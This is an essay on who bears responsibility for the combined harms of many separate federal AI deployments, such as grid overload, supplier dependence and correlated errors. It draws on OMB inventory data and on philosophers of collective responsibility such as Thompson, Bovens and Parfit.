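# Responsibility for the combined harms of many separate AI deployments

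## How separate AI adoptions add up to harms nobody decided on

A diffuse harm is one that many decisions produce together but none would cause alone. Traffic congestion is an everyday example, since no driver intends it or could cure it by staying at home. AI can produce diffuse harms because organisations adopt it one system at a time. One office buys a tool that sorts benefit claims, another buys one that summarises case files, and each purchase gets its own review. But the data centres behind these tools may draw on the same power supply, many of the tools run on the same few companies' models, and a mistake in one of those models can turn up in every office that relies on it. A review of any single purchase will tend to miss these effects because they come from the purchases combined.

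Here, a "deployment decision" is one organisation's decision to use one AI system for one purpose. The "total" is the combined amount of a diffuse harm, or of whatever causes it, across everyone who contributes. One example is all the electricity that a government's AI systems use in a year.

### What the US government counts

The US federal government is a large-scale example of this pattern. Each year its agencies must inventory their AI uses for a public list, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, compiles. The 2025 list has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety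 or access to services.

The list grew by nearly 70% from 2024 to 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive reports growth of 105%, but it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, which looks like an earlier count. OMB added late submissions for 2024 on a rolling basis, and its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had reached 2,133 uses by 23 January 2025. The 2025 figure is 69% above that, so the lower percentage is the better one.

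Some of the remaining growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump did not reflect a major change in the agency's AI use. Under revised reporting requirements, NASA had listed research projects that it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government-wide rise is about 51%. The number of agencies is also uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41, possibly because the higher figure includes agencies that filed only a short form. Many of the 3,611 uses are not running. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of OMB's file, lists 1,040 uses in full deployment, 440 pilots, 1,479 that have yet to start and 314 that have ended. The rest have no stage marked.

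Doubts about the data go back some years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal 2022. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of the twenty agencies that reported any uses had given complete information about them.

The largest gaps in the public list of AI uses are deliberate. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses, and the other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Contract records suggest how much this omits. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found that 28 of 441 agencies held such contracts. Defense held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in their newest batch,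 and 98.9% of the potential value (the most the government could end up paying). The public list of uses and the public record of contracts therefore cover largely different parts of the government. The contract search also misses AI included in ordinary software licences, which may be why fewer agencies hold AI contracts than report AI uses.

*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a follow-up article, reports that obligated funds (money the government has committed to pay) rose 966%, from $355 million to $7.2 billion, but a rise between those amounts would be about 1,930%. The correct starting figure is the $675 million in their earlier article, which does give 966%. The $355 million comes from a different series, the potential value of the contracts they collected for their 2022 study. Even the corrected comparison covers unequal periods,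 with 20 months of contracts in the first (January 2022 to September 2023) and 30 months in the second (September 2023 to March 2026). Obligations per month rose roughly sevenfold, while the raw totals rose nearly elevenfold. The follow-up article's contract counts of 472, 961 and 1,743 are not comparable either, because 961 is the first two batches combined, while 1,743 appears to be the third batch alone.

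For anyone interested in totals, the worst omission is that the form agencies fill in has no field for electricity, computing power, number of users or number of queries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out every field, including the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits, the vendor, the training data, privacy and testing. OMB also considers it impractical to list every off-the-shelf tool separately, so agencies may report each of twenty common uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, once for the whole agency.

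These are the uses with the most users. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at a conference covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot that 10,000 people use all day can take up only a line or two on the short form, while an experimental model being tried by three scientists gets a full entry. Because the 3,611 figure is a count of purposes, we can learn very little from it about volume, which electricity use depends on.

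### One adoption, from request to approval

This does not mean that agencies adopt AI carelessly. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an office that pays disability benefits wants software that reads claim files and recommends which claims to approve. Two OMB memos from April 2025 apply. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers using it.

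Under the buying memo, the agency first convenes a team of its own officials, likely from procurement, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budget and legal. The team lists the risks and makes an initial judgement on whether the use will be high-impact. This use will be, since the memo on use presumes that decisions on who gets critical federal benefits are high-impact. The agency then surveys the market, watches demonstrations under realistic conditions where practicable, and writes a call for bids that asks for protection against lock-in, where changing suppliers costs too much. It must test the proposed products as far as practicable, and the contract must let it keep testing afterwards with data that the vendor should not see. Before launch, an agency official must also grant an authorization to operate, which is largely a sign-off on information security.

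Because the tool is high-impact, M-25-21 sets further requirements. Before deployment, the agency must test it again against the outcomes it expects in the real world and write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment. Then one person signs to accept the risk, and OMB wants such officials to sit "at the lowest appropriate level". After launch, the agency must monitor the tool, train the staff who use it, and let claimants appeal to a human when appropriate.

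Each agency has a chief AI officer, a senior official who promotes and oversees its use of AI. That officer can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration from the high-impact steps by certifying it, and can waive individual requirements in writing. A tool that only summarises documents for staff would normally face none of those steps. OMB's buying memo does not cover common commercial products with some AI inside them, such as a word processor. If the company behind an agency's office software switches on a new AI feature, there may be no AI purchase for anyone to review.

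Agencies' practice also lags behind the rules. AI Analytics found no answer on pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses. Some agencies may have run the test without reporting it, and OMB requires an answer only for systems in full deployment. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses were missing some required information.

### What nobody has to ask

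Suppose the benefits office still does everything properly. It has answered questions only about its own tool: whether it works on these claims, whether it treats these claimants fairly, and whether the office could leave this vendor. Nobody has had to find out how much electricity the tool will use, how many other agencies already rely on the same model, or whether another department, running a different programme for many of the same people, has bought software that makes the same mistakes about them.

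OMB's definition of risk in M-25-21 covers only risks to the quality, safety, fairness or lawfulness of a decision or action that AI informs or makes. A data centre's power use is not a feature of any decision about a claimant, so it falls outside the definition however large it grows.

Some OMB provisions come close to addressing these combined harms. Under M-25-21, agency policies should aim, where possible, for models that need less computing power. The lock-in clauses deal with dependence, meaning that an agency cannot stop using a supplier's system in reasonable time without serious loss of function. In M-25-22, OMB also favours vendors whose pricing does not push an agency to spend everything with one company. But these provisions apply to one agency or one contract at a time. Forty agencies can each have a contract with a sound exit clause and still all be with the same supplier. If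 that supplier failed, all forty would use their exit clauses in the same week, and the remaining suppliers might not have room for them.

The Biden administration's memos went a little further. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advised agencies buying computationally heavy AI to consider its environmental impact, including the carbon emissions of the data centres. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) provided for an interagency working group whose findings would help to build "a more diverse and resilient Federal supplier base for AI". The 2025 memos replaced both documents and kept neither provision. I doubt that losing the environmental clause did much to weaken oversight of combined harms, because it only advised each buyer, and agencies had no figures to report and nobody to add them up. The working group mattered more, because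 its members would have looked across agencies.

There are decent reasons to review AI one use at a time. The same model may be harmless when it drafts a newsletter and dangerous when it screens asylum claims, and the people who understand the difference work in the office concerned. A central body that tried to vet 3,611 uses would be slow and would know less about each. But an office's knowledge of its own uses doesn't help it assess effects that arise only from many offices' uses combined.

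### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn named this problem in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Travellers often preferred to drive, fly or take the bus in good conditions, but in bad weather the train was the only reliable way in or out. Each traveller decided one trip at a time, fares no longer covered the railway's costs, and the railway ended the service. No one in Ithaca had ever had to decide whether the town should have a train. Kahn's test was to imagine asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year to keep the service available. He counted the closure as a market failure to the extent that the pledges would have exceeded the fares people actually paid.

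The decisions were small in scope more than in cost. A traveller chose only a trip, while the railway chose whether there would be a line. Similarly, each federal office picks an AI tool for the length of a contract. Together, these choices determine how far the government as a whole relies on the company behind the tool, though nobody decides that. Small decisions often add up to an acceptable result, and markets depend on this. The result tends to be bad when the people deciding do not bear, or cannot see, some of the effects of their choices.

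The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. About half of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, though no one had planned to destroy them. Hundreds of landowners had each converted a small tract. Odum saw the same process in lakes that slowly fill with algae as each new sewage pipe, road, housing development and farm field adds a few more nutrients. He recommended that scientists, planners and politicians consider the whole system, but it is hard to assign that job to anyone in particular.

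### How contributions combine

Separate decisions can do harm little by little, or do no noticeable harm until their combined effect grows too large. Each converted tract removed a piece of the marsh, whereas missed fares changed nothing a traveller could notice until the railway's losses grew too large and the whole service ended. AI deployments can combine in both ways, and they can also do harm by failing on the same cases at the same time.

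Total electricity use is the sum of what each agency uses. If forty agencies each ran an AI service drawing half a megawatt (the numbers are invented), they would draw 20 megawatts together. An agency that halved its use would cut the total by a quarter of a megawatt, whatever the other thirty-nine did. Where the harm rises in proportion to the total, as carbon emissions roughly do for a given mix of power plants, each contributor causes a small but definite part of it.

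Overloading the grid, by contrast, is a threshold harm, which appears or jumps only when the total passes a certain level. Suppose the local grid can spare exactly 20 megawatts for those services. Call that capacity *C*. The harm is zero as long as *T* is no greater than *C*, and large once *T* exceeds it. Forty agencies drawing half a megawatt each cause no harm, but when a forty-first joins them, the grid operator has to cut someone off. The forty-first tool got the same review as the first, and a reviewer who had asked about power would have found the same modest draw. The forty-first agency is not obviously to blame, since the total would have stayed within capacity if any one of the forty-one had not adopted its tool. On a real grid, private customers use the same capacity, so an agency could not work out how near the limit was from government figures alone.

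Correlated errors are mistakes that several systems make on the same cases, often because they share a model. Suppose three benefit programmes each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 5% of eligible applicants, and 100,000 eligible people apply to all three. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so about a dozen people get nothing. If the tools run on one model that wrongly rejects the same people each time, the chance is 1 in 20, and 5,000 people get nothing. Both cases produce 15,000 wrong rejections and a 5% error rate at each agency, so neither the agencies' own tests nor a total of all the errors would reveal the difference. Most real systems will fall somewhere between these extremes, because agencies adapt a model with their own data and instructions.

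Federal policy pushes somewhat towards the second case. In M-25-21, OMB requires agencies, with some exceptions, to share their custom-built AI code and models so that other agencies can reuse them. This saves money, and a model that several teams have examined may well be better than a new, unexamined one, but any mistakes left in it spread to every agency that reuses it.

### Two kinds of responsibility

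The claim that nobody is responsible for a combined harm can refer to backward-looking or forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility is blame or liability for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make something happen or prevent it. The official who signs for the benefits tool plausibly has some of both, with a duty to act if the tool performs badly and some blame or liability if it wrongly turns claimants away and the assessment contained warning signs.

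It is hard to find either for the overloaded grid. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people or bodies contributed. At its worst it ends in a responsibility void, in which a group brings about a bad outcome and no member can be held responsible for it. With forty-one agencies on the grid, a critic could tell each of them that its restraint would have prevented the overload. That is no longer true with forty-two, because the total would exceed capacity even if any one agency had held back.

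A named person or body could be given the duty to monitor and limit a diffuse harm without first settling whose fault the overload was. The nearest thing in the federal system is the council of chief AI officers, which OMB set up to coordinate agencies' use of AI and to share templates and good examples. Its listed tasks do not include monitoring or limiting the combined harm.

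## Why blame runs out when many agencies contribute

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the version he reprinted as *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he criticized philosophers for picturing the official as a "lonely leader" who gathers information and carries out decisions alone.

Thompson expected a closer look at each official to reveal more personal responsibility than critics find when they put all the blame on the person at the top or spread it over the whole group. People sometimes take his phrase to mean that nobody is to blame, but he thought that those who draw this conclusion give up too early. He took his conditions from ordinary morality: officials are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

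### One official and three conditions

An official might approve a benefits office's claims tool that draws half a megawatt, runs on a popular model and has passed all its reviews.

The usual test of causation asks whether an outcome would have happened without a person's action. By this test, an official who signs for one agency's AI deployment is a cause of total electricity use, because her deployment adds half a megawatt. If the grid can carry forty such deployments and forty-one agencies sign, she is also a cause of the overload. If forty-two sign, she can say that the overload would have happened without her.

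Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause and rejects it. If it clears one official, it clears all forty-two, and then nobody caused the overload they produced together. Following the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, he counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adopt the similar NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any forty-one of the forty-two agencies are enough to overload the grid, but forty are not, so each agency is a necessary member of some sufficient set and all forty-two are causes. The test does not measure how much a cause matters or settle whether so small a part counts morally.

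Dependence on a shared supplier works much like the grid. If a supplier to forty agencies fails and its rivals can take on only thirty of them, each of the forty helped cause the shortage.

One official has far more influence when errors are correlated. In the invented case of three benefit programmes that run the same model, 5,000 eligible people get nothing from any of them. If one programme had picked a model with unrelated errors, that model would have wrongly rejected only about 5% of those people, leaving about 250 with nothing.

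So she meets the causal condition every time. Ignorance is a stronger defence for her. Thompson accepts it as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and executives can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. She should know that her tool uses electricity. But the inventory form has no question about how much it uses, monitoring the grid's spare capacity is the grid operator's job, and she has no ready way to learn what forty other agencies are about to buy. To foresee the correlated errors, she would have to know which model the other programmes use and where it goes wrong.

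She has less excuse for not knowing how many agencies share a supplier. OMB's public list of AI uses includes vendors, so a diligent official could count how many other agencies report the same one. The count would miss defence and intelligence, and a vendor may be reselling another company's model, but it would still be a warning. Thompson also says that the standard of negligence should depend partly on how much the outcome matters to society, so officials would have a greater duty to inquire as the totals grow. Once somebody publishes the electricity total, an official no longer has the excuse of not knowing it and is negligent if she ignores it.

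Compulsion excuses her less. OMB presses agencies to adopt AI faster, and perhaps only two or three products meet the office's security requirements. Thompson thinks officials who say "I had no choice" are usually complaining that their options were limited. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having few options does not cancel responsibility, but anyone assigning blame has to specify the realistic alternatives. She could have asked for a smaller model or waited, though waiting would have been somewhat worse for people whose claims were already late. If only one supplier qualified, compulsion would be a fairly good excuse for the dependence on it, but still not for the electricity use.

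The blame that remains is narrow. Thompson recommends describing outcomes as specifically as possible because it is hard to blame an individual for the environmental damage of an oil spill, and easier to blame someone for failing to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, a critic could fairly fault our official for never asking the vendor about power, but that is much narrower than blame for an overloaded grid. Thompson concedes that even after we punish everyone as far as possible, the harm often "exceeds even the collective sum of the actions of individuals".

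The officials' blame runs out mainly because of what they could not reasonably have known, and only secondarily because there are so many of them. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman imagines several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains his view, each of them is fully responsible, and recruiting more pushers does not reduce anyone's share. This is a good reply to the idea that blame shrinks as more people contribute, but it does not help much with the combined harms of AI deployments, because the pushers can see the road, while the officials cannot see one another's decisions.

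### Bovens's four answers

If no official can answer for the total harm, perhaps someone else can. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described four options for complex organisations. Critics can hold responsible the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member for the whole, or each member for their own part. All four options work less well when the contributors are separate agencies.

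Holding the organisation responsible makes sense when an oil company causes a spill, because the company can pay. But the forty-one agencies are not a single organisation, and an agency accused alone can give the same defence as its official. Congress and the voters can blame the federal government as a whole, but it is itself only one contributor, since private customers were drawing on the same grid and the supplier's other clients may include banks, hospitals and state governments. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects more generally that blaming *only* the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, regardless of what each of them did.

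Blaming the person at the top is more promising in the federal case than it would be among forty-one unrelated city governments, because the president heads the executive branch and OMB writes the AI rules for its agencies. OMB's officials are also less able to plead ignorance than anyone in an agency, since they compile the whole inventory and decided which fields it would have. On Thompson's conditions, they probably deserve some blame for not asking about electricity. But their authority doesn't extend beyond the executive branch, and Thompson distrusts the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", because the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for anyone else often ends there. Where no one is clearly at the top, this approach fails altogether. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes this point about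 automated cars, which often come from networks of firms without a visible hierarchy, so it is hard to determine in advance who has command responsibility.

Blaming every member for the whole makes some sense inside one organisation, where people know roughly what their colleagues are doing and can object or resign. But an official at the Department of Agriculture had no chance to object to a purchase at the Treasury. This answer runs into trouble even within a single field. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish bodies that fund clinical research, applies the same four answers to health care and warns that if everyone is responsible for putting results into practice, no one might be.

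The remaining option is to hold each person responsible for their own part, which is closest to Thompson's own view and the fairest of the four. But when the harm comes from many agencies, every part can be in order. Each official answers for half a megawatt, a sound contract and a completed assessment. An auditor could examine all forty-one files and find no fault in any of them, even though the power had gone out.

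### Whether the agencies together could be to blame

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors define the problem more narrowly than Thompson. According to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. They give five versions, one for each sense of responsibility they recognise. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability look backward, while obligation and virtue look forward.

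Their definition presupposes a collective that is itself responsible, and it is doubtful that forty-one agencies on one grid form one. Giubilini and Levy (2018), in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, argue that a group can bear blame beyond that of its members only if it has its own identity, intentions and actions. They contrast such groups with what the philosopher Virginia Held called a random collection, a set of people who share some characteristic but have no method of making decisions as a group. People who drive every day and together warm the climate are one example. The drivers never decided anything together, so the collection did nothing beyond what each driver did. The same is true of agencies that happen to share a power supply or a model. Each agency is an organised body that can deserve blame, but the agencies have no method of making decisions together.

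If that is correct, the combined AI harms fall outside van de Poel's definition, but for the unwelcome reason that no individual or collective is guilty. Giubilini and Levy still allow that fairness may oblige each member of a random collection to do their share towards preventing a harm, and that anyone who does not is individually at fault. Their argument concerns only blame for the past, so it does not rule out giving a group duties for the future.

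Placani (2024) takes the other side in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*. She follows the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps in holding the unstructured group of greenhouse gas emitters "weakly" collectively responsible for the harm, and argues from this that individuals have a duty to cut their own emissions. The disagreement matters less for agencies than it seems, because both views assign duties to the separate members.

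Held herself thought that a random collection could be guilty of failing to organise. In her example, three pedestrians find a man under a collapsed building. They could free him by lifting the beams together, but they cannot agree on which beam to move first, and he dies. Held blames the group for not organising itself so that it could decide. Giubilini and Levy reply that this is only a way of blaming each pedestrian, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees. *Just a Cog in the Machine?*, which discusses researchers in the scattered field of nanotechnology, similarly suggests that individuals may have a "duty to collectivize".

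This charge fits federal agencies better than it fits strangers on a street. The philosopher Larry May describes a "putative group" that falls between a crowd and an organisation. It is still loose, but it has the leadership and solidarity it would need to organise itself. The agencies already have a council of chief AI officers, where members can raise any issue. If they knew that electricity was becoming a problem and never discussed it, they would deserve some blame for their silence, though not for the whole overload.

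### Two many-hands problems in AI

Writers on AI accountability often discuss the problem of many hands, but usually not for separate deployments whose harms combine. Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software while disclaiming liability for it. A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues reworked the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh followed AI services across the separate companies that produce, supply and use them, and pointed out that each company can see only a short way along the chain.

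In these works, the "many hands" are people involved with a single system. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a typical list: engineers, data curators, corporate executives, procurement officers, regulators and users. Porter and colleagues, who describe AI as an "exacerbated case" of many hands, illustrate their framework with a fictitious fatal collision between a crewless AI-enabled ship and a crewed one. They ask who was responsible for which part of it, and in which of four senses (causal, role, legal liability or moral).

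When a wrong decision reaches one claimant, an investigator can trace it from the agency to the reseller, then to the company that built the model, and perhaps to whoever prepared the data. Contracts often connect these parties, so they can settle in advance who pays for what. The electricity total can't be traced this way, because the forty-one agencies have no contracts with one another about power, and no claimant's file contains any record of the other forty. Better record-keeping would make it much easier to trace errors through a supply chain, but the grid could still fail even if every chain had perfect records.

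Some of the supply-chain findings carry over to unconnected deployments. The NESS test works equally well for both, as the example of the forty-two agencies shows. Porter and colleagues' criteria for role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position, also apply. Any duty to monitor a total would have to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Cobbe, Veale and Singh's point about limited visibility applies more strongly, because an agency can question its own supplier but may not know who else shares its power line. Liability clauses do not transfer well, because they bind only the parties who sign them. Nobody can blame the computer for the electricity total, because every system may be working as designed.

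Correlated errors involve both supply chains and multiple agencies, because a flaw in one developer's model can reach several agencies through separate chains. The developer knows at least some of its other customers, so an investigator who traced one claimant's wrongful rejection back to the model could learn more about who else uses it than she would by staying inside the agency. Research on supply chains is therefore most useful for harms that come from a shared supplier's product, and much less useful for harms caused by sheer volume.

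### Choices that leave nobody responsible

In the cases so far, blame has run out because officials lacked knowledge. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether the structure of a decision can leave nobody responsible even when everybody understands the situation. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold people responsible for an outcome if they can act autonomously, their conduct was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. They call an outcome a responsibility void if nobody meets all three conditions.

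The simplest example is two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for going where he went, but neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had an option with better odds.

Correlated errors can have the same structure, except that the goal is for agencies to choose differently. Suppose two agencies must each choose between two equally good models, X and Y, without knowing what the other will do. Claimants are better off if the agencies choose different models, because the same people are then less likely to lose both benefits. If all four combinations of choices are equally likely, each agency has an even chance of matching the other whichever model it picks. If both pick X, each is responsible for choosing X, but nobody is responsible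 for the match.

The agencies could easily close this void by calling each other, or by following a rule that they choose in turn, since the second agency could then pick Y on purpose. The void also depends on the models being equally popular. If 80% of agencies use X, an agency that chooses X has an 80% chance of matching any given other agency, while one that chooses Y has a 20% chance. An agency that knew this and chose X had a better option, unless Y was so much worse at the job that choosing it would have been unreasonable.

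On these conditions, all forty-two agencies are responsible for the overloaded grid, provided they knew the facts, so there is no responsibility void. By not adopting the tool, each could have made sure that it did not help cause the overload. Braham and van Hees assume throughout that the agencies knew the facts. Their earlier draft *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) had already called claims of shortfalls in individual responsibility "too quick".

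*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. When forty-two agencies decide at once, none can guarantee a working grid by staying out, so adding the forty-second agency reduces the number of responsible agencies from forty-one to zero. This definition seems too lenient for assigning blame, since it accepts the excuse that Thompson rejected, but it is more useful for preventing harm because it tests whether any agency could have stopped the overload on its own.

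Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid voids only if it allows what they call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, a hiring committee is choosing between Ben and Alice, who are both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for his field. Only the chairman is responsible for both. Reviewing AI one use at a time fragments responsibility in much the same way, with one official answering for fairness to claimants and another for a contract's exit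 clause, which is tolerable as long as somebody answers for the feature that causes the harm.

Combining decisions under one owner can close a gap, but it matters which decisions. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three factories beside three lakes. The first must dump its waste in lake A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in A or C. Two loads in one lake kill the fish. (For a modern version, the lakes could be three regional grids with room for one new system each.)

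If the factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is ever responsible. If they choose in turn, the third factory can sometimes decide the outcome. When the first has picked A and the second B, the third can save the fish by picking C. But if the second picks C, the fish die whatever the third does, and nobody is responsible. Putting the first two factories under one company does not help, because the third can still dump its waste on top of theirs. Putting the last two under one company does help, because that company can save the fish whatever the first factory chooses, and so is responsible whenever they die.

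Other results are more drastic. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, with perfect information, a mechanism has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group in effect chooses one member to decide. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) start from the opposite worry, that sharing responsibility among several people obscures who is accountable, and arrive at the same kind of mechanism. These theorems cover small, simplified models in which everyone knows which outcomes are harmful, but they give reason to doubt that a council could close the gap by exchanging information while every agency keeps full control of its own purchases. Someone needs control over enough of the remaining decisions to prevent the harm.

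### Thompson's remedy

Thompson arrives at a milder version of this from the study of government failures. He proposes asking who is responsible for the way an organisation makes its decisions, as well as who is responsible for an outcome. Searching for the people who designed that structure in the past brings back the problem of many hands, since the people who noticed its defects may not have been the ones with the power to fix them. He therefore argues for "prospective design responsibility", in which a government names specific people in advance to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many other people contributed to the failure.

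Appointing an overseer for the AI totals is appealing because it removes the excuse that protected the benefits official, who could say that watching the grid was not her job and that she had no way of knowing about it. An overseer's job is to know the totals, so the overseer should be able to claim not to have known only if somebody withheld the information.

Thompson argues that adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough and that new offices are needed. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands", but thinks these hands are different because their responsibilities are precisely defined. The people in these offices should also be independent and knowledgeable, requirements that mirror his conditions about compulsion and ignorance. The two requirements are hard to meet together, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

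He illustrates the approach with three disasters, and calls his accounts of them sketches rather than conclusive assessments. Disasters are a convenient starting point because they prompt commissions of inquiry. A slow drift towards one supplier may never lead Congress to appoint a commission, so people overseeing the combined effects of AI deployments would have to start work without one.

The bipartisan commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks deliberately avoided naming individuals at fault. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Its report instead blamed a "failure of imagination", which Thompson finds useless for redesigning an office because it does not identify which office to redesign. The commission did propose a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but the director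 never received the budget and personnel authority to do the job. An overseer of AI's electricity use who could only write letters to agencies would similarly lack the authority to do the job.

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Several agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had overall authority. The main one, the Minerals Management Service, had to both encourage drilling and keep it safe. Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed regulation even without the agency's notorious corruption. The government later split the agency into three. Chief AI officers also both promote and oversee their agencies' use of AI, which makes them poor candidates to limit total use.

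Thompson also wanted a citizens' advisory council for offshore drilling, because the experts on both sides come from the same circles. Alaska got one after the Exxon Valdez spill, but a bill to require them in other regions failed in Congress.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 is the closest of the three to the AI case, because the contributors were mostly separate firms. Thompson focuses on the credit rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to some very risky securities. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The Senate adopted an amendment under which an independent board would have assigned a rating agency to each new bond issue, so that banks could no longer shop around.

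Thompson likes the board's limited role. It would have chosen the agencies based on their performance, maintained the standards and left a record of who chose whom, without rating bonds or supervising the agencies' daily work. He offers this as an answer to the worry that every overseer needs another overseer, each repeating the work of the one below. A body responsible for the combined harm of AI deployments could work the same way, monitoring the total and setting the terms without approving all 3,611 uses again. But Congress dropped the proposal from the final law, so the board was never tested.

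## Whether one agency's small contribution counts

Whoever takes charge of the total can expect nearly every agency to say that its own use is too small to matter, so cutting it would help nobody. An agency could make this excuse even if it knew exactly how close the grid is to its limit and how much power every other agency draws.

### The excuse and the torturers

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) gives the best-known version of the argument that one small contribution makes no difference. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. Climate change will be just as bad whether or not he takes the drive. He went through the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and found none that he could defend. He still grants that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps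 feel ashamed.

People now say much the same about chatbots. Google estimated in 2025 that a median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, an agency whose 10,000 employees each send twenty prompts a day would use 48 kilowatt-hours a day, less than two average American homes use. If the agency stopped using the chatbot, its claimants might wait longer for decisions, and there would be almost no effect on the country's emissions.

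An agency can't rely on all of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, though. He was writing about private individuals, and he thought governments do have a duty to deal with climate change. A federal agency is part of a government. It could fairly answer that the duty belongs to Congress or the White House, but it would then be conceding that somebody should set a limit and that the agency will have to follow it.

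Derek Parfit devised the standard test of the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses one button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

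If being too small to notice is a good excuse, every torturer has it, and a thousand people are in agony without anyone having done wrong. Parfit held instead that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. But a federal agency differs from his torturers, who do nothing worthwhile with their machines, while the benefits office is trying to pay disabled people on time. His example therefore shows that the excuse doesn't always work, though it might still work for one agency's electricity use.

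### A small chance of a large effect

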